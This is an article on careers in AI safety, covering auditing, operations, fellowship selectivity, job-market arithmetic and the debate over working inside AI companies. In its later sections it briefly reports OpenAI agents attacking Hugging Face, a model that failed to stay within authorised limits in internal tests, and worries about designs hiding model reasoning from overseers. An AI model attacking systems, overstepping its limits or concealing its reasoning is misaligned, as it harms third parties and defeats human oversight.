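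The work calls for someone who can read technical evidence and compare it with the wording of a rule. Employers have not yet settled what qualifies a person to do this, so candidates may have to demonstrate each skill separately, for example through evaluation or security engineering experience and through audit experience in another industry. Other jobs already include parts of this work. UK AISI's security engineers build automated ways to show that their systems meet the relevant standards, and METR's cloud engineer would benefit from knowing SOC 2, a common standard for security audits.

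An auditor's job is to find faults, but a clean report could mean that there were none or that the auditor missed them. A company can satisfy every rule and still have a dangerous model if the rules require the wrong tests. Auditors may also find it hard to report bad news to the company paying them.

### Operations, fieldbuilding and grantmaking

Operations staff handle contracts, payroll, recruitment, offices and internal systems. Organisations can usually hire finance or legal specialists from any industry, but they find it harder to recruit people to run a research programme or manage its staff, since that work requires some understanding of AI safety. Senior operations staff are particularly scarce because candidates who know the field well tend to be junior, and experienced managers from business often know little about it.

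A good head of operations lets an organisation hire more researchers, so one measure of their success is whether it grows without becoming disorganised. Experience managing people is the clearest evidence of skill. It was crucial for METR's director of operations, according to a summary on the job site Hirebase. Respondents to the survey Barnes reported also recommended startups as places to gain operations experience.

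The same skills are useful for running an organisation. The 80,000 Hours job board listed 349 leadership openings over the three years, with titles such as director or head of department. Slightly more than half were tagged for management skills, 35.5% for operations and only 8.6% for research. The tags record only a job's main skills, so leaders may still need to understand the research.

Fieldbuilding means recruiting, training and connecting people and organisations in AI safety. A fieldbuilder might run an entire fellowship, including finding mentors, choosing applicants, organising housing and helping participants look for jobs afterwards. Much of this is operations work, but the fieldbuilder also has to know which skills employers will need in a year or two, which few people outside the field have had reason to learn. Candidates usually show they can do the job by having organised something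 similar, such as a university group. Fieldbuilders can easily count how many participants found jobs, but it is much harder to work out how many would have found them without the programme.

Grantmakers decide which people and projects to fund. They read proposals, question applicants, consult experts, estimate what a project would achieve, and later check what happened. Daniel Dewey was a grantmaker when he studied MIRI's research agenda in 2016. Only a few dozen people make grants for AI safety, and funders often hire fairly junior candidates. This makes the job more accessible than its influence would suggest, but it also means someone with little professional experience may be judging whether an organisation should exist. Feedback is slow, and grantmakers seldom learn what rejected applicants would have done with the money.

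### The people employers struggle to find

In the 2025 survey, 38 people who ran leading AI safety organisations told Barnes and Benjamin Todd what they lacked. Four kinds of candidate seemed especially hard to find: people who would make great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who already knew about AI.

A chief of staff helps a leader run the whole organisation, which takes a combination of skills that few people have. Mandarin is useful for understanding Chinese AI companies and policy, and 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* treats China-related safety and governance as a separate career path. EU citizenship probably matters because some public institutions can hire only EU citizens. It is hard to acquire, but an EU citizen with relevant policy experience may have an advantage that a list of technical skills would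 not show.

The survey is weak evidence of how many jobs are available. Barnes did not report how many respondents mentioned each profile, and an employer may struggle to find a chief of staff but need only one. Security experts are not among the four profiles, although nearly half of the openings at the big AI companies required security skills. Perhaps few of those companies took part in the survey, or perhaps employers need many security staff but can find them by recruiting from a large existing profession and retraining their own engineers.

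Barnes found the responses encouraging, and told readers they often did not need ten or more years of experience or a rare skill. Several respondents said that a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant experience, might need only a fellowship or a BlueDot course in AI safety to learn enough about the field. They made an exception for technical research. Some engineering jobs are also exceptions, such as METR's, which requires eight years of cloud experience. Candidates who meet an employer's requirements may still face a lot of competition.

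Respondents strongly advised candidates to make their work public by writing articles, building useful tools or making videos. Employers want to see that a person can do the job and will take the initiative, much as METR does when it sets a work test. Engineers and policy analysts can do this without anyone's permission, but the advice is less useful to a future chief of staff, whose best work may be confidential or known only to colleagues. That candidate will probably have to rely more on references and on meeting employers in person.

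## Whether newcomers can get these jobs

Benjamin Todd, who ran the survey of 38 leaders with Barnes, largely shares Karnofsky's optimism. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), recorded in May, he argued that almost anyone can help the transition to advanced AI go well, even without a technical background. People who believe this will start applying for jobs, but many employers have more work than their staff can do and nobody with time to teach a beginner.

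Both accounts can be true, because a person may be able to help without finding anyone who will pay them to do it. Someone who quits their job before applying could therefore lose a lot of income.

### Why employers want people who need little supervision

The fullest account of employers' views comes from MATS, for which John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They were typically founders or heads of a team or programme, and they worked at AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety organisations, think tanks, funders and government bodies. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and concentrated on technical work, so the findings on governance come from fewer conversations. Teichman calls the result a synthesis of impressions, and he rarely says how many people held a view.

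The main shortage was of senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, and extra funding does not change that. Organisations short of supervisors wait to hire someone who can choose their own questions and contribute right away. Some larger employers had the opposite problem, with staff ready to supervise but no permission to create more posts.

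This caution makes sense for each employer but is bad for the field as a whole. Future supervisors will most likely come from people who are junior now, so the shortage will continue if every employer waits for someone else to train them.

Personal recommendations matter so much because an employer with no time to correct a bad hire needs to know how a candidate works without help. A degree does not show this, and a paper with six authors does not show who had the idea. Teichman's interviewees therefore gave more weight to the opinion of a colleague who had worked with the candidate for months than to credentials, interviews or publications, as long as they trusted the colleague's standards. They had little use for ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

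MATS has an interest in this conclusion, since its fellowship provides these recommendations and it was asking for donations when it published the findings. But BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports something similar, based on conversations with more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. They most wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared a great deal about AI risk.

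BlueDot is more hopeful about where such people might come from. Few candidates have five years of experience in AI safety, so the employers it spoke to would accept a strong record on similar projects elsewhere. It describes an engineer who has shipped good code at a big technology company or a fast-growing startup and can turn vague requirements into a working system. It also describes a policy lead who has worked directly with government and knows how to get a memo to the right person. BlueDot says these people mostly lack context, which its own free 30-hour course provides. But BlueDot is promoting that course, and a beginner could finish it and still lack the experience these examples have.

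### Experienced people from other fields

If BlueDot is right, a capable professional should be able to learn about AI risk and get hired fairly quickly. *New talent is coming to AI safety* gives reasons for doubt. It draws on 25 interviews, 18 with professionals trying to move into the field and seven with organisation leaders and people who work on recruitment. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience, in areas such as law, government, technology and healthcare.

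One of them went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with senior staff and a work trial. Another offered to volunteer and still found it hard to get in. Several did not know which parts of their careers employers cared about, and three organisations admitted they had trouble judging credentials from outside the field. In the discussion below the article, someone with more than 20 years in public health wrote that several people had called former government employees too rigid for AI work.

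Employers had plenty of applicants. One received 670 applications for a single post, and a hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage. Yet some posts stayed open for months, partly because applicants use AI to tailor their CVs to the advertisement, which has made CVs less reliable. A recruiter had spoken to people who could not discuss the experience listed on their CVs. Another organisation found that some candidates with impressive operations backgrounds did badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

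Some employers would also rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. This caution is easier to justify when a bad hire would use up scarce supervision than when the candidate has managed people for 20 years.

Most of the professionals interviewed came forward after an earlier article about problems with hiring, so people who changed careers easily are probably missing. The interviews show that experience in other fields does not reliably get someone a job in AI safety, but they cannot show how often it fails to.

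### How a fellowship works as a trial

A fellowship gives a newcomer a chance to earn a recommendation that employers will trust. The fellow spends a few months on a project, and a mentor sees how well they choose questions, how fast they work, how clearly they explain results and how much help they need. The mentor may then hire the fellow or vouch for them to other employers. This lets employers learn a lot, at little risk, about someone they wouldn't yet hire permanently.

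Anthropic runs its own fellowship programme, so the company that supervises a newcomer's trial may also hire them. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 65% have published work from their fellowship. An earlier description, *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, reports that over 40% of the first cohort joined the company full-time. That rate may have changed as the programme grew. The programme it describes offered $3,850 a week for four months, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, and did not require a PhD or previous experience in machine learning.

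Some of Teichman's interviewees wanted longer trials, saying that a three-month project was often too short to show whether a researcher could work independently or did well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials used purely for hiring, which would let them see four or five times as many people but produce less research. Teichman also suggested that mentors complete a standard evaluation of each fellow, so that employers could compare fellows from different programmes.

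Fellowships depend on the same scarce supervisors as permanent jobs. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage* (2026) describes a programme that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. The programme can grow only by finding more mentors or giving each one more people to supervise. It now runs three cohorts a year instead of two, which creates more places but also more work for mentors (MATS, 2026).

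### Getting a fellowship

By one estimate from April 2026, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, one of the best-known, is less selective. It made offers to 126 of 2,203 applicants (5.7%) for summer 2026, down from 33% in summer 2022, its first round with open applications.

| Track selected | Applicants | Offers | Share receiving an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
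| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

Applicants could select several tracks, so the rows overlap, and an offer in one track also counts towards any others that person selected.

The largest cut came in the second stage, when a language model scored each application against set criteria. On the empirical track, research skills made up half the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS then reduced the research score of anyone whose experience was less relevant to the projects they had applied for, and applicants from a distant field kept only 60% of it. For example, someone from an unrelated science who earned 80 out of 100 for research would drop to 48, which lowers their total by 16 points. MATS has a good reason to prefer relevant experience, because its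 fellows have only about ten weeks, but this scoring is far from what you would expect in a field that can use whatever skills a person has.

A low acceptance rate can also understate a candidate's chances, because many people apply to several programmes. Someone with an independent 5% chance at each of seven fellowships would have about a 30% chance of at least one offer. Real chances are not independent, since a weak research record counts against an applicant at every programme.

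yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, describes applying to seven programmes, which took about 60 hours in total. The applicant already had a first-author conference paper and an internship testing AI systems for weaknesses. MATS took 22 hours, including a coding test with a perfect score, and ended in rejection. Astra, a similar fellowship in Berkeley, took 17.5 hours and made an offer, as did ERA, another paid programme. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), an unpaid online programme that accepted about 18% of applicants, first sent a rejection. Two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag were surprised by this and got in touch, and the organisers reversed the decision. Plainly, one rejection is weak evidence that a person is unsuited to the work.

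Other applicants have only been rejected. In *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships*, an undergraduate had read many papers and done some research on the robustness and security of machine learning, but could not tell whether this was the wrong experience. In *On failing to get EA jobs*, an early-career applicant reports mostly first-round rejections, from programmes including GovAI, a governance research organisation. A GovAI representative had warned that it was "so competitive it's probably not even worth applying".

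Pivotal, another research fellowship, encourages people to apply anyway. *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship* estimates that its application takes most people two to four hours, and argues that even a rejection tells them something about their fit. The first point is reasonable for a single application, though Pivotal benefits from having more people to choose from. The second is weaker, because applicants seldom learn why they were rejected. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) analyses letters from more than 20 organisations. Almost all of them invited people to reapply, and nearly half recommended BlueDot, which is little help to someone who has already taken its courses. The exceptions included ML4Good, which runs introductory training and has seven versions of its letter, and MATS, which sent long, personal comments on the work test to one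 person who had reached its third stage.

Some rejections are fair. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, a hiring manager at Apollo Research describes reaching the final stage at several organisations in 2022 without getting an offer. In hindsight, the manager thought each of them had picked a clearly better candidate.

### How many fellows find work

The usual estimate is that about 80% of former fellows go on to work in AI safety. MATS has reported this figure for its alumni from before 2025. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* reports a similar figure for 647 people from nine fellowships.

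Clay calls his 80% figure directional, and it may not hold for every programme. He found people through LinkedIn, where someone who has left the field may be less likely to mention a fellowship. He used AI tools and his own judgement, not a formal definition, to decide who worked in AI safety. A third of the sample came from MATS, which may place its fellows better than most programmes, and some people in the sample were still on a fellowship. The figure also doesn't show how many would have found safety work without a fellowship.

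In Clay's sample, 21.5% of fellows had done at least one other fellowship, and 11.1% had done one afterwards (20.2% at ERA and 6.9% at MATS). A second fellowship may give somebody the six months they need to change careers, but it can also mean that the first one did not lead to a job.

The bigger worry is the number of people completing technical research fellowships, estimated in April 2026 at 2,000–2,500 for that year. McAleese counted 620 full-time-equivalent technical staff in September 2025. Annual growth of 21% would add about 130 posts in a year, or one for every 15 to 19 fellows.

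The true ratio is almost certainly lower. McAleese missed university researchers and many people at AI companies, and employers also need to replace staff who leave. Some people attend two programmes in a year, so the total counts them twice. Others, particularly those who attend part-time programmes, return to a degree or a previous job, as they may have always intended.

Even with generous allowances, there are too few jobs for the fellows who want them. If the real headcount is twice McAleese's, the most that one of his readers suggested, and grows at 26% a year, the rate implied by his totals for 2022 and 2025, there would be about 320 new posts in a year. Replacing the 15% of staff who might leave each year would add nearly 190, making about 510 in total. The lower estimate of the number of fellows is 2,000. Removing a fifth for double counting, then a quarter of the rest for people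 who do not want a safety job yet, leaves about 1,200, or more than two for each post. The allowances for turnover, double counting and other plans are guesses. But fellows also have to compete with experienced engineers and academics, and with fellows from earlier years.

This makes it hard to believe that the 80% rate will hold for everyone finishing in 2026. Eighty per cent of 2,000 is 1,600 people, more than two and a half times the technical workforce McAleese found. Either many of them will do work he would not have counted, such as a PhD, independent research or another fellowship, or the rate will fall. The 2023 and 2024 cohorts were smaller, so their strong record is weak evidence of how people finishing now will fare.

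### Engineers and researchers

Engineers have the widest choice of routes. People who want to do research usually need a fellowship or a convincing independent project, but those who already build secure systems or run large computing clusters can apply directly to employers that need those skills, such as METR and UK AISI. Teichman's interviewees warned that frontier AI companies often fill production safety jobs with their existing engineers, who already know the code and the standards it has to meet. Outsiders have a better chance in safety research, particularly if they specialise in something like evaluating language models.

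Newcomers risk choosing the wrong route into AI safety. *I got into AI at the worst time possible* describes how a cybersecurity worker quit in autumn 2022 and took a grant to spend a year learning alignment research. ChatGPT came out two months later, and the writer was soon getting rejection emails that cited 400–700 applicants per job. The writer had reached some final interviews at big companies but could not tell whether to persist, and feared permanent unemployment. Commenters suggested security work to help stop people from stealing models. Security later became the skill that the large AI companies asked for most often on the 80,000 Hours job board, so the writer's cybersecurity experience might have been the best way in.

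An engineer can learn a lot about whether the work suits them before giving up a salary. A weekend hackathon shows whether they enjoy open-ended experiments, and the free materials from ARENA, a technical training programme, show whether they can follow the methods. Reproducing a paper takes much longer but tests whether they can finish a project when the instructions are incomplete. SPAR accepts part-time participants and gives them a mentor, who may later act as a reference. These options reveal little about working in a large company's code, which is one reason Teichman suggested giving fellows access to shared systems like those used at work.

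### Policy staff

Government posts have citizenship, clearance and location requirements that apply however skilled the applicant is, so policy candidates should check whether they are eligible before they do any training. Think tanks and AI companies may have fewer formal restrictions.

Teichman found that many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies existed or how a legislature differs from the executive. Reading can fill only part of that gap, so he recommends placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, which he considers far more useful than a solo policy project. Horizon, for example, runs a fellowship with placements in Washington, and Talos prepares people for European policy work.

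Candidates can try the written part of a policy job by responding to a public consultation. This takes a few evenings, in which they read a proposal closely, choose one or two useful changes and explain them to officials. Someone who dislikes this will probably dislike a policy job. A consultation response does not test whether they can build relationships or put up with months of negotiation for a partial success, so a short internship or a conversation with someone in the job is worth arranging before moving to another city.

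### Generalists

Generalists, the field's word for people in operations, fieldbuilding and management, have the least clear route. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* lists nine technical programmes, eight policy programmes and five generalist programmes for newcomers doing a first mentored project. The generalist programmes include one for journalists, one for communications and one for organisers of university groups. The author used Claude to compile the list and admits that the categories are debatable, but the gap for operations staff is obvious. Many of them rely on personal connections or apply to research fellowships meant for people with different skills.

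The usual advice to write in public may not suit generalists. In the discussion of *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, doubted its value. He advised candidates to "clearly demonstrate success in the thing you are trying to get hired for", though he accepted that generalists can find this hard.

Candidates can test whether they can get something done with little guidance by running a local event or doing a few days of freelance work for a small organisation. A satisfied client can also become the trusted reference they lack. An experienced manager has less need to prove basic skills than to learn about the field, so a short introductory course and conversations with several heads of operations may be a better use of the time.

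### Starting without a job or fellowship

*Stop applying and get to work* advises people who keep getting rejected to find something that needs doing and do it without waiting for anyone's approval. Its author began a full-time career change in March 2025, spent about seven months mainly on applications, and became discouraged. The advice is meant for people who can motivate themselves, have enough savings and expect powerful AI soon.

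Working alone directly tests the independence that employers say they want. But a beginner working this way has no supervisor to point out that the question was badly chosen or that the experiment could not answer it, and working without pay becomes expensive after a few months. Someone who still has a job can try it one evening a week, with a set finish date and a specialist who has agreed to criticise the result.

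A full-time fellowship is a bigger commitment, but it does not always require resigning. The autumn 2026 MATS cohort runs from 28 September to 4 December, so someone whose employer allows ten weeks' leave could take part and then return to their job.

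## Working inside an AI company or outside it

Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors offer some of the best-paid jobs in AI safety, and they also build the models whose risks those jobs are meant to reduce. People who work there can study the most powerful systems directly and may persuade the company to handle them more carefully. They may also help the company build dangerous systems sooner, or make the company look safer than it is.

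### Karnofsky's case for working inside

Karnofsky, who has family and professional ties to Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours that some ways of reducing risk require a company to have leading models. Of these, he is most excited about developing safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy. An outsider can propose a safeguard, but company staff can try it in a real product and fix the many problems they find. He compares this work to the development of solar power, which took a lot of research before it could compete with coal.

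A company can also put pressure on competitors through recruitment. If good researchers prefer employers with a strong safety record, other companies have to improve their records to hire them. A company can also tell the public what powerful models do in tests and in everyday use, which helps even if no competitor changes anything. For instance, Anthropic's Clio system tracks trends in how people use Anthropic's models while protecting customers' privacy.

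Wiblin objected that the least careful company might cause the disaster even if the others behave well. Karnofsky replied that the side with most of the resources usually wins, just as police usually contain criminals despite having to follow more rules. If careful companies run most of the world's AI systems, he expects those systems to help catch the dangerous ones. He agrees that this depends on other companies copying the safeguards or governments requiring them. The police analogy is weakest for biological weapons, because a terrorist needs only one model that will help.

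### The case against

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes leaving Anthropic after nearly two years, having risen to lead a research infrastructure team. Zarkesh left partly out of a growing doubt that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's good intentions are part of the problem. People who believe their employer is the most responsible have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, so they can justify weakening a safety rule that might let a competitor overtake them. They also have a reason to think badly of competitors, since Anthropic's speed is harder to defend if other companies would be equally careful. Zarkesh believes Anthropic has accelerated the race by advancing the frontier and pushing OpenAI and Google to respond, and that its suspicion of competitors and of China has made cooperation harder.

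Other critics object to how companies advertise safety jobs. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that recruiters who repeat companies' descriptions of themselves make those companies look more careful than they have been. In the discussion of *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*, the person who runs the board agreed that OpenAI had been significantly manipulative, but 80,000 Hours continued to list jobs there.

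Safety research may also help a company sell its products. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a method adapted from safety research, and customers will pay more for a model that does what they ask. Karnofsky acknowledges that some people see such methods as commercial innovations but does not try to settle the argument. Even excellent safety research could make a company's next model more profitable, which would help pay for the one after it.

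Critics also say that safety staff lose when their advice conflicts with commercial aims. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until he resigned in February 2026. He wrote in his farewell letter, quoted in Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He gave almost no details, so it is hard to know which decisions he meant.

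Much of the disagreement is about how much one employee speeds up AI development and whether safety staff can change what a company does.

### How much one employee speeds up AI

Karnofsky thinks that if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly. If Anthropic dropped out, he expects its competitors would be delighted and find it easier to recruit. He thinks too many developers simply want to win, so one company's restraint gives them no reason to stop. People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma assume instead that the companies would all rather slow down and keep going only because the others do.

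Wiblin suggested this was less true in 2019, when there were fewer companies and their leaders were more worried. Karnofsky agreed that cautious people could have caused a bigger slowdown then, though still a moderate one. He also thinks the extra time would have been worth less, because people were not doing much with the time they had.

If he is right, a single employee makes very little difference to the speed of the field. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 cautious people left and progress slowed by 5%, or about 18 days a year. Each departure would account for about 26 minutes a year on average. The figure would be higher for someone who leads a team training models and lower for most people who test them.

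But his view of the other developers looks weaker than it did in July 2025, when he said he would be embarrassed if everyone turned out to be secretly hoping for a slowdown. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed "pacing" frontier research. OpenAI later published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Companies normally keep these figures secret. Zarkesh calls their release an olive branch, because companies could use the figures to agree on a shared pace, but adds that OpenAI may expect such a measure to favour it.

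Public statements are easy to make, and none of this proves that either company would stop if the other did. But the more willing the companies are to slow down together, the more harm each does by racing, and the harder it is for an employee to argue that someone else would have done the same.

Karnofsky has noticed that when safety staff leave a company, the company tends to replace them with capabilities researchers. A safety researcher who joins a careless company may therefore free one of those researchers to go back to making models more powerful. He advises candidates to consider this before choosing a company because it seems to need them most.

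An employee whom the company could replace next month adds little to the race, but executives also have little reason to worry if that employee threatens to leave. A researcher they cannot replace has far more influence, but also does more to keep the company ahead of its competitors.

### OpenAI's safety teams and three dismissals

In 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. It dissolved another safety team in February 2026. According to Landymore, one former Superalignment member said he quit because the company was putting newer, shinier products ahead of safety.

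Closing a safety team does not end all of a company's safety work. In May 2026, OpenAI was recruiting a safety researcher for its Preparedness team, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent*. But staff scattered across a company have lost a manager whose job was to argue for them. The closures show that OpenAI's executives could break up a safety team when they chose to, though they reveal little about what its members had achieved.

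In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times, gives both sides' accounts. The three say they had raised concerns about new model designs that could make AI systems harder to understand. Current models write out much of their reasoning, and investigators used it to find out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Balesni and colleagues drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that would hide this reasoning, and he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

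OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, and denies that it punished them for speaking out. It was investigating a leak about its model designs and suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, was involved. Some of the three had messaged him on Signal with disappearing messages turned on. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thought OpenAI's reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed for each person. OpenAI has not explained the alleged breach in enough detail for an outsider to judge.

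The researchers had some influence while they worked at OpenAI. Korbak argued for giving METR more access to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and put him on the team that worked with METR. His pressure may have helped, but Greenblatt had also publicly called for an investigation. OpenAI's research leaders say they agree that keeping models' reasoning visible requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

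Korbak reports that former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. If he is right, the dismissals weakened the remaining safety staff, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. OpenAI had already fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, officially for sharing a document with outside researchers. By his account in *OpenAI #8*, the company told him that it would have given him only a warning if he had not written a memo about its security.

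### Anthropic's pause pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) mentions the change while covering a later resignation. Zarkesh counts the pledge among the safety policies that gave way to competition.

But not all safety staff wanted to keep such a pledge. Seven months earlier, Karnofsky had argued that a company that stops alone does little for safety if its competitors carry on, and may do harm by giving up its position. Much of his job at Anthropic was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company should take as its models improve. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and says the original version let a company continue if competitors were going ahead with equally poor protection, as long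 as it was open about this. He wanted the policies to push companies to prepare and to give regulators something to build on. He thought some companies had since made promises they would not keep.

One safety employee's argument may therefore have led to the removal, which is poor evidence that commercial staff simply overruled the safety staff. But Karnofsky was speaking for himself, and it is unclear how much his opinion counted. A pledge that draws someone to a company may later change, perhaps with the support of colleagues who care as much about safety as they do.

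Karnofsky would judge a company by comparing about 20 of its decisions with those of its competitors, and he advises against trusting it because of any single promise. Candidates who are still unsure can do useful work elsewhere without trusting any AI company.

### The employees' letter and public resignations

In the summer of 2026, Wang and other employees of major AI developers signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, published in late August, shocked Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic. He announced his resignation on 9 September and warned that AI could cause human extinction.

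People had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before. This time, important staff still at Anthropic publicly supported the warning, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Within a week, AI companies' chief executives were calling for a slowdown, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Amodei called his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a title close to that of the employees' letter.

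The order of events suggests that staff influenced what the executives said, but the executives may have been responding to the attack itself or expressing views they already held. METR's investigators, who worked outside the companies, also contributed by producing the evidence that alarmed Coxon. His position at Anthropic gave reporters a reason to listen to him.

Resignations do not always have this effect. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned in the same week of February 2026. Anthropic removed its pause pledge later that month.

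Karnofsky told Wiblin in 2025 that he constantly and openly described the situation as terrifying while keeping his job, and that this seemed to make little difference. He expected a big political change to come from new evidence or a visible incident. The events of 2026 fit that prediction quite well, and suggest that staff have the most influence just after something has gone wrong in public.

### Pauses, delays and a draft law

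OpenAI paused some training in August and September 2026, both times after incidents involving its agents. Later in September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

The shelved release is the best of these cases for people who want to run evaluations inside a company, because a test result appears to have changed a commercial plan. The employees who designed and ran the tests can reasonably claim some credit, though executives had to decide to act on the results. The effect was temporary. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November, according to Zvi in *AI #195*.

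It is harder to say who deserves credit for Anthropic's delay in training its next model, which gave the company time to improve alignment and security. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as explaining that six weeks is a very substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei did not say who had argued for it. Mathur adds that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, so security staff had at least given executives a good idea of the amount of work involved. Even Zarkesh considers the delay a meaningful sacrifice.

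Critics outside the company seem to have had more influence on a federal bill that Anthropic had privately circulated. Under the bill, only the Commerce Secretary could ask for a halt to dangerous training, by persuading a single court in Washington that the risk was imminent. Any order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also have overridden much of what states require of AI companies. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about the states. Wiblin thinks its proposed changes still leave out the most important power, the ability to stop training.

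He also thinks this kind of pressure works because companies fear their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys. If so, outside critics depend on sympathetic people inside. But Anthropic had promoted the bill so quietly that many of its employees would have found it hard to object in time.

### How employers compare

Karnofsky would send eight or nine of every ten talented people who care about safety to the most responsible AI company they can find, and the rest to companies that need them more. He thinks people work better among colleagues who agree with them, and he does not want careless companies to gain an advantage in hiring. His impression is also that people who went where they were needed more have been more disappointed. His advice is only for people who have already decided to work at an AI company. Jobs outside these companies differ from jobs inside them in more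 than pay.

| Employer | Access to models | Pay | Freedom to publish | Independence | Job security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Direct, with limits on the most sensitive details | Highest, often with shares | The company decides | Low | Managers can close teams or move staff quickly |
| Government institutes | Varies with companies' cooperation | Usually below company pay | Secrecy rules may apply | No stake in company profits, but ministers set priorities | Often good, unless priorities change |
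| Nonprofits | Ranges from public models to access inside companies | Varies widely, usually without shares | Good, except for confidential information | Good, but funders matter | Depends on grants |
| Universities | Mostly public models | Usually below company pay | Best | Good, but grants influence topics | Strong in permanent posts, weak in temporary ones |

The gap in access has narrowed for a few outsiders. In autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware, tools and internal systems. Anthropic employees may share most information with them, but not model designs. METR staff can therefore watch how Anthropic works without owning its shares or reporting to its managers. Other nonprofits and most academics have nothing comparable.

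A company that gives outside researchers access can also limit what they say. OpenAI ran a trial in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems, and METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. Company employees may have even less freedom. Landymore reports that before the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, he accused it of discouraging research critical of AI's effects and of turning his team into a propaganda arm. Academics rarely need a company's permission to publish, but they may not be able to study its newest models before their release.

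Karnofsky sees neutrality as the main thing nonprofits can offer in place of powerful models. Neutrality is very valuable when someone has to tell a government whether a company's safety claims are true, because an employee of the company may be less convincing even if they know more.

### Salaries and company shares

Segye Ilbo found Anthropic advertising $350,000–500,000 for an alignment researcher in October 2026. OpenAI offered $380,000–500,000, plus shares, for research on reducing risks from its most advanced models. The Preparedness job that IBTimes UK described in May paid $295,000–445,000. Even Anthropic's fellowship stipend would come to about $200,000 if it lasted a full year.

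Pay elsewhere is harder to compare. Even Resolution, which pays well for a nonprofit, cannot match the shares that AI companies give employees. *Current openings at AI Security Institute* lists no salaries, so applicants have to check each advertisement or ask.

An employee who leaves a company may give up more in shares than in salary. Companies usually hand over shares in stages, a process called vesting, and people who leave early lose any shares that haven't vested. Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $1.2 million that vest evenly over four years. Resigning after one year means giving up $900,000. If the share price has doubled by then, it means giving up $1.8 million, so leaving is more expensive when the company is doing well.

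Shares can also affect the judgement of someone who has no plans to leave. An employee with $2 million in shares might have to advise on a delay that would lower the company's value by 3%, which would cost that employee $60,000. Most people would sincerely deny that this influenced them, and some would be right, but their colleagues would all have a similar interest in finding reasons to go ahead.

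Karnofsky accepts this is a serious concern and says people should not simply trust him or anyone else at an AI company. He adds that ideology and personal history distort judgement too. Zarkesh saw this at Anthropic, where people had built their identities around doing good and found it very uncomfortable to ask whether their work was harmful. A higher salary at a nonprofit would not remove that problem, and nonprofit staff also have careers and beliefs to protect.

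Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, according to Zvi. A listing makes shares easier to sell once any restrictions on employees expire, and anyone who sells no longer gains when the price rises. Coxon has pledged to donate his shares, which removes the personal profit, but a donor who wants to give as much as possible still has a reason to hope the company does well.

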